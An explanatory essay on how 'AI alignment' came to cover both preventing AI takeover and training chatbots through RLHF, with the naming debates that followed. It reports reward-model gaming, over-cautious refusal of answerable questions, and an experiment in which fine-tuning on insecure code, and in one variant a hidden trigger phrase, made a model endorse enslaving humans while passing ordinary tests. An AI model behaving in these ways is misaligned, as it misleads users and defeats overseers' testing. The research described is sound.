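# How "AI alignment" came to mean chatbot behavior as well as existential safety

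## From preventing AI takeover to training chatbots

AI alignment is a field of research that aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. The phrase came into use in the mid-2010s among researchers who feared that machines much more intelligent than humans might pursue goals that would end human control, or human life. From about 2021, companies that build chatbots also used it for the training that makes a language model helpful, truthful and polite, and that teaches it to turn down some requests. (A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot is a language model that people can talk to.)

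People now call AI systems "aligned" in two different senses. In the takeover-avoidance sense, an aligned system does not pursue goals that would end human control or human life. A superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would be called aligned in this sense if it had the chance to seize power and did not take it. In the chatbot-training sense, an aligned system behaves as its developer or its users want, including in what it refuses to say. A chatbot that declines to tell a rude joke about a user's colleague is aligned in this sense if its developer wanted it to decline. Achieving one kind of alignment does not ensure the other. A company could build a reliably polite chatbot without knowing how to keep a superintelligence from seizing power, and a superintelligence that left people in charge might still tell rude jokes its developer did not want.

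### Why "Friendly AI" became "AI alignment"

The takeover-avoidance sense of "AI alignment" developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had long called the subject "Friendly AI". MIRI had always meant that term to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim. But according to a later account by Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, the institute dropped it because "friendly" suggested that the only job was to give the machine good values. MIRI wanted a blander name and coordinated with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to introduce "AI alignment".

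In a November 2014 essay, Russell wrote that the danger comes from machines that make excellent decisions in the service of the wrong objective. A typical textbook AI maximizes a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. If the formula leaves out something people care about, a capable system may sacrifice it. Russell therefore called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He thought researchers would have to solve this "value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people, so the phrase has covered everyday products almost from the start. Elsewhere he described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns what its owner likes.

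MIRI focused on superintelligence. In *Our new technical research agenda overview* (23 December 2014), the institute announced a report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced a second agenda, on design principles that would keep increasingly autonomous learning systems aligned with "the interests of the operators".

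Yudkowsky (2015) gave the widest definition in *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work. He defined alignment as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world", which covers almost any obstacle between a powerful AI and a good result. The image behind the word is narrower: in the copy of *AI alignment* on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky compared an AI to a rocket, which somebody has to point in a particular direction once it exists.

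Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI, preferred a narrower definition. He had been writing about the "control problem", a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he switched to "alignment" in 2017 after an email discussion with MIRI staff. In April 2018 he published a definition of what it means for an AI, A, to be aligned with a human operator, H: "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano meant the word to describe A's motives, so better knowledge would make A a better assistant but no more aligned. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is mistaken but still aligned.

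Christiano's notion is now called intent alignment, and the wider one is called outcome alignment. An AI can have either without the other. A well-meaning AI that accidentally starts a war is aligned in its intent, but the outcome is terrible. An AI that wants to kill everyone might still produce good outcomes if its developers confine it so well that it never gets the chance.

Participants still disagree about how broad the early usage was. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, told Christiano that MIRI had used the word broadly before Christiano narrowed it. Christiano replied that MIRI's 2014 definition was close to his own, and that a Yudkowsky talk Dai had cited was all about giving an AI the right goals. When he learned how old Yudkowsky's reference entry was, he accepted it as evidence of an early broad usage, but he would still say only that some people used the word broadly,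 or that they used it too vaguely to agree on anything. The documents do not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky's entry is dated March 2015, but he revised it in January 2017, so its present wording is firm evidence only for the later date. That is still early enough to show that the word had no single meaning before anyone applied it to chatbots. Bensinger regretted the "messy patchwork" of definitions and blamed MIRI's failure to coordinate properly with Russell.

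When someone calls alignment the most urgent problem in the world, the research they are recommending depends on how they define it. Dai worried that under Christiano's definition, work on helping people understand their own values, or on protecting those values from manipulation by AI, would no longer count as "alignment" and would look less important. Christiano agreed that definitions shouldn't settle priorities, but he wanted a separate name for a problem that he thought called for separate methods. He later used "intent alignment" for his own version.

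Both sides took the subject to be very capable AI and the catastrophes it might cause. The word "alignment" spread with that meaning, partly because the earlier label, "AI safety", had come to suggest things like self-driving cars. A newsletter and a research forum took the name in 2018, Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in 2020, and OpenAI had an alignment team, which later applied the word to a product.

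### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The word "alignment" came to be applied to chatbots through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and others developed it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. It suits tasks where people can recognize a good result more easily than they can define one. For example, nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

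Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

Then, for each of about 33,000 further prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

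The pairs train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The difference between two rewards stands for how likely a human rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

probability that the rater prefers the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(first reward − second reward))

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the answer the rater preferred and 0.5 to the one the rater rejected. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 0.20. If the rater had preferred the other answer, the probability would have been only 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training therefore makes a much larger correction when the reward model gives the rejected answer the higher reward.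 The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss.

In the last stage, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer in place of a human rater, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, a language model trained long enough this way will learn to produce answers that score well but aren't good. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted away from the one trained on the demonstrations. The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the natural logarithm is about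 2.3, so with a penalty weight of 0.1 the answer's reward falls by 0.23.

The equations record which answer the rater chose, but not why, and they contain no term for honesty, harm or human survival. Training therefore teaches something like honesty if the instructions tell raters to choose the more accurate answer, manners if they favor the more courteous one, and political caution if they favor the one that takes no side on a disputed election. Ouyang and colleagues found a harmless example of this effect after telling their raters to reward a readiness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

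### The word moves with the method

Three months before the InstructGPT paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, redefined "aligned" for chatbots as helpful, honest and harmless. To count as harmless, and therefore as aligned, an AI had to meet two very different demands. It should not be offensive or discriminatory, and it should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

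The redefinition was deliberate and had a practical reason. Earlier work on alignment had been speculative or confined to specialized systems, which Askell and colleagues thought was understandable because no general-purpose, highly capable AI existed to experiment on. Large language models made such experiments possible. They first tried just a long prompt of 14 invented conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant, which they placed before the user's request. They shared the concern that extremely capable AI might pose a different kind of problem, and they proposed to establish an aligned baseline with current systems before moving on to stronger ones.

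They also knew that people meant "subtly different things" by "alignment". In an appendix they considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that always responds to human feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them. They likened it to corrigibility, a term from the takeover literature for an AI that does not resist correction. Of the ideas they discussed, this was the closest to the older concern with keeping control of AI. They thought it a good candidate but left it in the appendix, and the formula that spread was "helpful, honest and harmless".

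The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 used the formula too, and it shows how easily the meaning could shift. Ouyang and colleagues observed that large language models often produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concluded that such models are "not aligned with their users". They attributed this to an ordinary mismatch of objectives. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is a different task from following an instruction. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments of the same sort.

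Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, even when it had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the original GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT gave invented information about half as often as GPT-3, in 21 percent of cases against 41. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. This argument presented alignment as a way for a company to improve its product, which nobody had said of preventing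 an AI takeover.

Christiano co-wrote the paper, and his definition is still recognizable in its stated aim of training models "that act in accordance with user intentions", where the user replaces the operator H. But this aim left out motive. The researchers wrote that they could not measure honesty, because that would require comparing a model's answer with what it believes, and the model is a "big black box". They instead measured whether its statements were true, and otherwise relied mainly on raters' preferences. A system that behaves well while aiming at something else fails Christiano's test, but it scores as well as a sincere one when raters compare outputs.

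Obedience to the user also conflicted with harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals for later work, so InstructGPT usually did as it was told. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, it wrote text much more toxic than GPT-3's. That is better alignment if the goal is to follow the user's intent, but a failure if the goal is to be harmless. This conflict was part of the chatbot-training sense of "alignment" before the public had a chatbot to use. Developers would have to decide when a model should follow its user and when it should follow a content policy, meaning the developer's rules on what the model may say, should say or must refuse.

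The researchers who applied the word to chatbots still knew about the older problem. Ouyang and colleagues cited Bostrom, admitted that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and defended it because it gave clear feedback about what worked. They added that several proposals for aligning superhuman AI use RLHF as a building block. Their experiments could not answer the empirical question of whether success with chatbots carries over to superhuman systems. Researchers at Anthropic had similar doubts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), they called their definition of an aligned assistant pragmatic and worried that their techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface".

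ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, almost a year after the new usage appeared. OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT and said that it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The announcement promoted the model's ability to "reject inappropriate requests", but OpenAI admitted that training a model to be more cautious leads it to decline questions that it can answer correctly.

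The announcement discussed safety and usefulness but did not use the word "alignment". But ChatGPT brought a model trained this way to an enormous audience. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025) says it soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had changed the meaning of "alignment" in technical papers, and ChatGPT gave millions of people a reason to come across the word.

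### The chatbot-training sense becomes standard

A year later, *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) noted that alignment had attracted "unprecedented attention in the past year" from researchers, developers, policymakers and citizens, but still lacked a shared definition. The paper borrowed the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term with no fixed referent that different groups can rally around because each gives it its own meaning. Few people object to aligning AI with human values, but they disagree once they have to specify which values.

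Developers who train a model on human ratings have to give the raters some instruction. Kirk and colleagues classified these instructions along two lines. A developer can ask raters for something broad, such as the better answer, or name specific traits such as honesty. It can also define those traits in detail and treat disagreement among raters as error, or let raters apply their own understanding and treat disagreement as information. Their examples of specific traits with detailed definitions included OpenAI's guidelines for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers, which dealt with political bias and controversial subjects. InstructGPT's contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The researchers who wrote their instructions had already acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own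 preferences as well as the contractors'.

Kirk and colleagues argued from a reading of the literature and did not count how often each meaning occurs. That is enough to support their main claim, because the definitions they collected clearly differ. Some researchers wanted AI to match human intentions, while others wanted it to match human goals, preferences, values or norms of communication. The takeover-avoidance sense comes last, in a footnote where they mention people who take alignment to include "mitigating far-future notions of 'x-risk'" (existential risk). Nine years after MIRI announced a research agenda on aligning superintelligence, specialists in language models could treat that meaning as marginal.

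The newer meaning of "alignment" now appears in textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, last revised in October 2026). Xiao and Zhu begin their chapter on alignment by noting that the term's meaning varies between fields and over time. The older meaning they give comes from machine translation, where aligning a Chinese sentence with an English one means matching the corresponding words. They write that people now use the term more broadly for bringing a model's outputs into line with human expectations. Their first examples of what can go wrong are a model that does not follow instructions and one that produces harmful or biased text. They divide the making of a language model into pre-training and alignment, and they include demonstrations, RLHF and even the wording of a request to a finished model under alignment.

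## "AI notkilleveryoneism" and the search for a separate name

Some of the people who used "alignment" for preventing a takeover noticed that the word was changing before ChatGPT came out. On 7 October 2022, in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that he usually told people he cared about "alignment". But the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill", and he might soon need a new one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

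Soares did not want to go back to "AI safety", because to him it suggested that researchers would succeed if they built a machine that was harmless and useless. He counted an AGI as safe if running it carried no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought anyone who could get the risk that low could easily push it much lower. Existing AI already met this standard, but the hard part was to build a system that met it and was powerful enough to keep anyone else from destroying the world with a worse one.

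### Christiano's fear of a backlash

Paul Christiano raised a more specific worry in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. He defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants, where in 2018 he had written "operator" instead of "designer". Under the later definition, a chatbot that refuses a user's request because its developer wants it to is aligned.

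Christiano worked on the problem mainly because unaligned AI might cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at 10 to 20 percent, "high enough to obsess over", but he didn't argue for the figure there. He also thought chatbots were useful for research because they often did things their designers didn't want. Researchers could test methods on them that might later help prevent a takeover. He was especially interested in training models to be honest, which he expected to become harder once AI made claims that people could not check.

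He worried that companies were using alignment methods to make very cautious chatbots. If they presented these chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who found them frustrating might equate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it. One commenter said this was already happening. Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the new version seemed worse at drawing people. The commenter knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine to train an alternative. This example shows that users resented the filter, but not that they blamed alignment research. Another commenter did make that connection, complaining that "alignment" had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics".

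Christiano responded by separating making AI steerable from deciding how it should behave. If the technical work succeeded, developers could choose whether their systems wrote sexual content or gave political opinions, customers could choose between developers, and legislators could set limits. As an alignment researcher, he took no side in those decisions, except to say that developers should not deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. When a reader asked how he would apply that rule to GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, he said he would first test whether it could kill everyone if it tried. He thought it was not capable enough, and his answer did not consider how it behaved as a chatbot.

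A commenter replied that this separation depends on customers having a real choice. If a few companies built all the best models and gave them the same ideology, people who disliked the result might reasonably blame the research that had made AI easy to steer. Christiano expected competition and the law to prevent this. He added that people who fear AI in their opponents' hands should resist AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody can control it.

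### A name too blunt to dilute

By early 2023, people worried about extinction had a deliberately clumsy alternative to "alignment" as a name for the effort to stop AI from killing all humans, "AI notkilleveryoneism". Legost's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a copy of a Wiktionary entry, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with coining it that year. One of the earliest firmly dated uses is in Soares's post *Deep Deceptiveness*, from 20 March 2023, which MIRI also carried on its website. The post opens by announcing a neglected class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the old word in brackets to explain the new one. Yudkowsky's own first use is harder to date.

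The name "AI notkilleveryoneism" was meant to be too specific to apply to a chatbot's manners. Yudkowsky had complained that "AI safety" now meant fundable, "relatable" topics of short-term interest. One forum commenter argued that nearly everyone in history would agree on whether an AI had obeyed the rule "don't kill everyone", while ideas of what counts as a mean remark change quickly. Even so, Wiktionary defines the new name as AI safety meant to prevent "harms such as literal human extinction", and "such as" allows for the smaller harms that the name was supposed to exclude.

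For a while the name spread. In *AI #3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz used "Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes" as a label for a type of commentary he had been working through. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (Worley, 2023), a short post from May, welcomed a new openness about the danger. Worley added that it still felt weird to discuss stakes "higher than merely killing all humans", which the name does not cover. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also mentioned the name that year. But the Alignment Forum's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)*, an index of posts about vocabulary, lists one titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb".

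A 2025 essay, "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers", concluded that the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" had failed to catch on among the people it was meant to describe. The essay is hostile to their politics, but this conclusion is believable because even writers who discussed the name sympathetically said they didn't use it. According to the essay, other groups took over "AI safety" and then "AI alignment", and the movement gave up each name rather than fight for it. Its members had no agreed name, so critics called them "doomers". One critic who used that word complained that people called it rude but also told him that "AI safety" now meant a different group.

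### Existential safety, superalignment, aimability and goalcraft

"AI existential safety" is older and more formal. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), the researcher Andrew Critch used "existential safety" to mean preserving humanity's existence and "existential risk" to mean extinction. Nick Bostrom, who popularized "existential risk", also applied it to disasters as bad as extinction that leave some people alive. If an AI seized power forever and kept a few million people in captivity, Bostrom could call this an existential catastrophe, even though the AI would not have killed everyone.

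"Existential safety" refers to an outcome, however it is achieved, so it covers treaties between governments as well as technical work. A 2023 forum post gave several reasons to distinguish it from intent alignment, Christiano's narrower notion. One was that a moderate improvement in intent alignment might mostly increase the demand for AI. Another was that even perfect intent alignment might not be enough, because people could do terrible things with the power it gave them. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, "the world might end by noon".

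OpenAI kept the popular word and added a prefix. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. It promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. The term "superalignment" is defined by how capable the system is, so it excludes training present-day chatbots but would include teaching a superintelligence to be polite.

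A forum post from late 2023 proposed splitting "alignment" into "aimability", which is making an AI do what its creator intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft", which is working out which goals would lead to the best results. The post described Twitter polls in which people split about evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant, though the polls reached only people who happened to see them and so can't show how common each meaning is in general. The post compared the combined field to a "Gud Car Studies" that puts engine designers together with people who write navigation software. It warned that researchers might crowd into aimability, where it is easier to show progress and publish a paper, and leave the choice of goals to whoever wanted it.

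The distinction between goalcraft (choosing an AI's goals) and aimability (getting the AI to pursue them) is close to Christiano's. It would not have solved the problem that "notkilleveryoneism" was meant to solve, because neither term separates extinction risk from everyday chatbot behavior. Deciding that a chatbot should refuse rude jokes is goalcraft, and getting it to comply is aimability. A superintelligence raises the same two problems.

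### Had anyone corrupted the word?

*OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a forum post from early 2023, bluntly stated the complaint behind the new names. It said that the goal of alignment was to keep AI from killing everyone, so a model that keeps giving toxic or biased answers is not misaligned. It compared OpenAI's use of the word "alignment" to greenwashing and suggested calling it "Alignment-washing".

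Christiano replied that "alignment" had never meant only that. Stuart Russell, MIRI, Bostrom and he himself had all described the problem more broadly. He called Yudkowsky's definition in terms of good outcomes "absolutely terrible", because it lets people call anything they think important "alignment". For example, someone who believes that less biased AI would make the future better can use the word for work on bias. Christiano thought his own community had defined its words badly and smuggled disputed factual claims into the definitions, so it had no clear term for anyone to steal. He had some sympathy for "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name for the specific problem of an AI that deliberately kills everyone.

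The post's author conceded that "alignment" had probably never referred exclusively to extinction, and narrowed his claim. He argued that teaching GPT to understand instructions better makes it more capable, and that OpenAI was wrong to call this alignment. Christiano partly agreed. He would also call it a gain in capability if the model learned to understand an instruction, but he would call it alignment if the model already understood the instruction and training made it comply. Some of the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT was therefore alignment even in Christiano's sense, although it had nothing to do with extinction.

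Christiano was right about the definitions, but a reader in 2016 would have taken "alignment research" to be about machines smarter than humans. People who complained that the word had drifted were describing a real change in what it usually brought to mind.

Other critics objected that "kill everyone" overstates what many users of the phrase believe. One commenter saw a substantial chance that AI would kill at least a billion people, but thought an AI that took over was less than 50 percent likely to kill literally everyone, because it might be slightly kind or might gain from trading with others who wanted humans alive. The commenter compared the name to calling opposition to Vladimir Putin "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism", when the realistic fear is a catastrophic war. Yudkowsky himself had sometimes mentioned the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a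 billion years later. Whether an AI kills everyone or only takes permanent control may matter little to someone who cares mainly about the distant future, but it matters to people who want to know whether their children will survive.

### Does chatbot training help prevent a takeover?

A second name may only divide people who should work together if the work that makes chatbots behave is also solving the older problem. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued along these lines in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, a reply to Christiano. He accepted the warning about a backlash but thought that people worried about extinction were causing more hostility themselves by dismissing everyone who worked on present-day harms. He considered those harms important in their own right and expected work on them to help with existential safety later. For example, developers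 of self-driving cars need ways to detect unfamiliar situations, and engineers improving video recommendations have to work out what people want rather than what they click on. Laws against discriminatory AI might also create audits and delays that hold back more dangerous systems.

Casper's examples make such a benefit plausible, but they were predictions. One reader agreed with his individual points but thought they didn't support his title, because some problems, such as detecting deception by a very capable AI, might get no attention unless a separate group worked on them. Casper didn't dispute this. By "not separate" he had meant only that the two kinds of work overlap.

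By 2026 some researchers saw chatbots' behavior as evidence that alignment was going well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organization Redwood Research, argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that "intent-alignment is basically happening". He likened current models to the world's smartest 12-year-old, very nice and somewhat naive. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment made no further progress.

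Garriga-Alonso gives two reasons for his position. First, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they pick up an understanding of human values that earlier researchers didn't know how to give a machine. Second, progress has been gradual, and he does not expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, so developers can get alignment wrong many times and learn from each failure. Yudkowsky still fears there is too little time to learn this way.

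Leike, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, also values the chance to improve safeguards from one model to the next. But he told Transformer that researchers were "still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because the models of the time weren't really superhuman. People could still check most of what those models did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects trouble to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide its actions. Dalrymple's lower figure is still a one-in-20 chance of extinction.

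A 2025 experiment shows how hard it can be to draw conclusions from a chatbot's good behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions. The further-trained model's rate of misaligned answers was much lower on a wider set of questions.

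The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model on secure code, and also when the user in the examples asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. The effect apparently depended on the assistant harming an unsuspecting user. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen a well-behaved chatbot.

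These results support Casper's view that the two kinds of work overlap, since training on a mundane task changed what the model said about human control. If bad conduct spreads this way, good conduct may too, as Garriga-Alonso would hope. But the researchers did not intend to make a model that praised the enslavement of humanity, and the version with the trigger shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still be misaligned. The experiment also cannot show what a system with the means to take over would do, since GPT-4o had no such means and its hostility was limited to text.

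The evidence therefore justifies having two names, though not splitting the research into two fields. When people use one word for both goals, "alignment is going well" sounds like a claim about the risk of takeover, even though the evidence for it comes from chatbots that could not have taken over.

### "Safety" and "alignment" trade places

David Krueger, an AI researcher who has long worked on extinction risk, made a similar complaint in a pair of posts in 2026. The first was mainly about the term "AI safety", which had also been diluted. In Krueger's view, people worried about extinction adopted that label around 2015 to look more respectable, and broadened it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but it also meant researchers could work on "AI safety" without any interest in extinction. Some who did care about extinction began to say "AI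 existential safety", and others said "alignment". In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger described "alignment" as the more popular term and more specific to existential safety.

Five years later, a researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". "AI safety" is again common shorthand for existential safety, though it still covers other concerns, and "alignment" has become the word for ordinary work on language models.

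In the second post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger argued that the loose use of "alignment" makes the situation look safer than it is. A developer who calls a model aligned usually means that it seems aligned to the developer. Verifying that a model is aligned is a separate problem, which Krueger calls assurance and thinks may be much harder. The word also makes alignment sound all-or-nothing, but every existing model sometimes misbehaves, and nobody knows how much misbehavior would be tolerable in a more powerful one. And a translation program that does what its user intends is much easier to build than an independent agent whose values are close enough to people's that they could safely put it in charge.

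Krueger added that solving the technical problem would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. AI could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit, or with a small group planning a coup.

Krueger gave no count of how often people make these mistakes, and not all optimism depends on them. Garriga-Alonso, for instance, specified that he meant "intent-alignment". He could be right to be optimistic about that, but the company in Krueger's example would still have an obedient AI and care only about profit.

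## Objections from ethics writers and from opponents of speech rules

Krueger described a hypothetical company that cares only about profit, but other critics thought the need to sell chatbots had already distorted alignment research. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay by Jessica Dai in *The Gradient*, argues this at length.

### Alignment as product development

Dai argued that people who spoke of preventing extinction were in practice "building a product that people will pay for". She didn't think they were insincere, but OpenAI and Anthropic need customers, and RLHF, which trains a model toward answers that raters prefer, suits that need almost perfectly. She called marketers' focus groups the original version of RLHF. "Helpful, honest and harmless" was Anthropic's research goal, and she thought it was also the biggest selling point of its chatbot, Claude.

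Christiano's intent alignment makes the problem look manageable because it requires only that an AI try to do what a person wants. Dai objected that this assumes the intent is "known, clear, and uncontested". People want conflicting things, and some want to hurt others. A company can avoid this problem because a rough average of what raters like is good enough for a generally useful product, but it is much less clear that such an average would prevent a catastrophe.

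She also thought that preference training changes how a chatbot sounds more than what it can do, while the fear of extinction had always been about AI's capabilities. The reward model learns what helpful and harmless answers look like, so training favors text that looks that way. A chatbot that has learned not to use racial slurs can still reproduce a stereotype. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian student, a woman whose name began with M, ChatGPT named her Mei Ling and Claude named her Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent.

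One request to each chatbot can't show how common such stereotypes are. The contrast between sound and substance is also overstated, because preference training made InstructGPT less likely to invent information, which matters to anyone relying on its answers. But Dai was right that polite behavior doesn't remove an ability, since a model trained to refuse a question about explosives may still be able to answer it.

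Much of the reply to her can be drawn from her own concessions. She did not want the companies to stop this work, and she did not claim that their methods would never help against concrete harms. She also acknowledged that many people who fear extinction shared her complaint about the focus on products. And a method can be good for both business and safety, as reliable car brakes are. The commercial appeal of RLHF isn't evidence that it would fail on a superintelligence, though it is a reason to check.

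Her point about unspecified intent has since received some support from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values. The review found that 79 percent neither defined nor described "values", 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 percent did not specify whose values they meant. The InstructGPT paper was an exception because it specified whose preferences it used.

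These figures describe research on preference training better than alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers on learning from human feedback, including the InstructGPT paper, and drew their sample from later papers that cited them, so it makes sense that most of the sample was about preferences. The readers also had to make difficult judgments. Pairs of readers agreed about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.22. (Kappa is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It can be low even when raw agreement is high, if most papers get the same answer.) The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though an error of a few points would not change the overall picture.

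### Present harms and the people responsible

Other critics objected that the vocabulary of alignment distracts from the harm AI is already doing and from the people who could be held accountable for it. The dispute became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers who studied the social effects of AI criticized the letter for focusing on speculative dangers while companies were already causing real harm.

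Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, described the stereotypes behind this quarrel in order to argue against them. In the stereotype, "Ethics" people care about discrimination, inequality and the treatment of workers, while "Alignment" people care about extinction and regard it as a technical problem. Bristow and colleagues found fault with the labels on both sides:

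| Term | What they thought was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Ethics" | Concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position too, and readers often reduce "ethics" to a short list of faults in AI models. |
| "Safety" | If it refers only to extinction, it implies that a biased policing system is not a safety problem for the people it affects. |
| "Alignment" | It can be a euphemism for harm, and it suggests that two well-defined things only need to be brought into line. |

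Suppose a bank's software unfairly gives someone a low credit score. If the bank calls this a "misalignment", the problem sounds like a fault in a machine. Calling it "discrimination" would invite the customer to ask who chose the software and whether the bank had broken the law.

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, were more worried about priorities. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argued that when superintelligence is described as inevitable, people ask how to align it instead of asking which AI systems they want. They thought this suited AI companies, which could fund research on a distant danger and look responsible without answering for what their products do now. They took long-term risks seriously but objected to calculations in which even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied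 by a practically endless number of future people, outweighs any present injustice.

Some people who worry about extinction don't need that calculation. At a 5 percent risk, the low end of Dalrymple's estimate, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is about 400 million. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could still consider that an emergency. Müller and Spielkamp would reply that such percentages are personal judgments, not observed frequencies. The disagreement is about how likely a takeover is, and changing the vocabulary won't settle it. Bristow and colleagues also thought that different estimates of this risk lay behind many of the other disputes.

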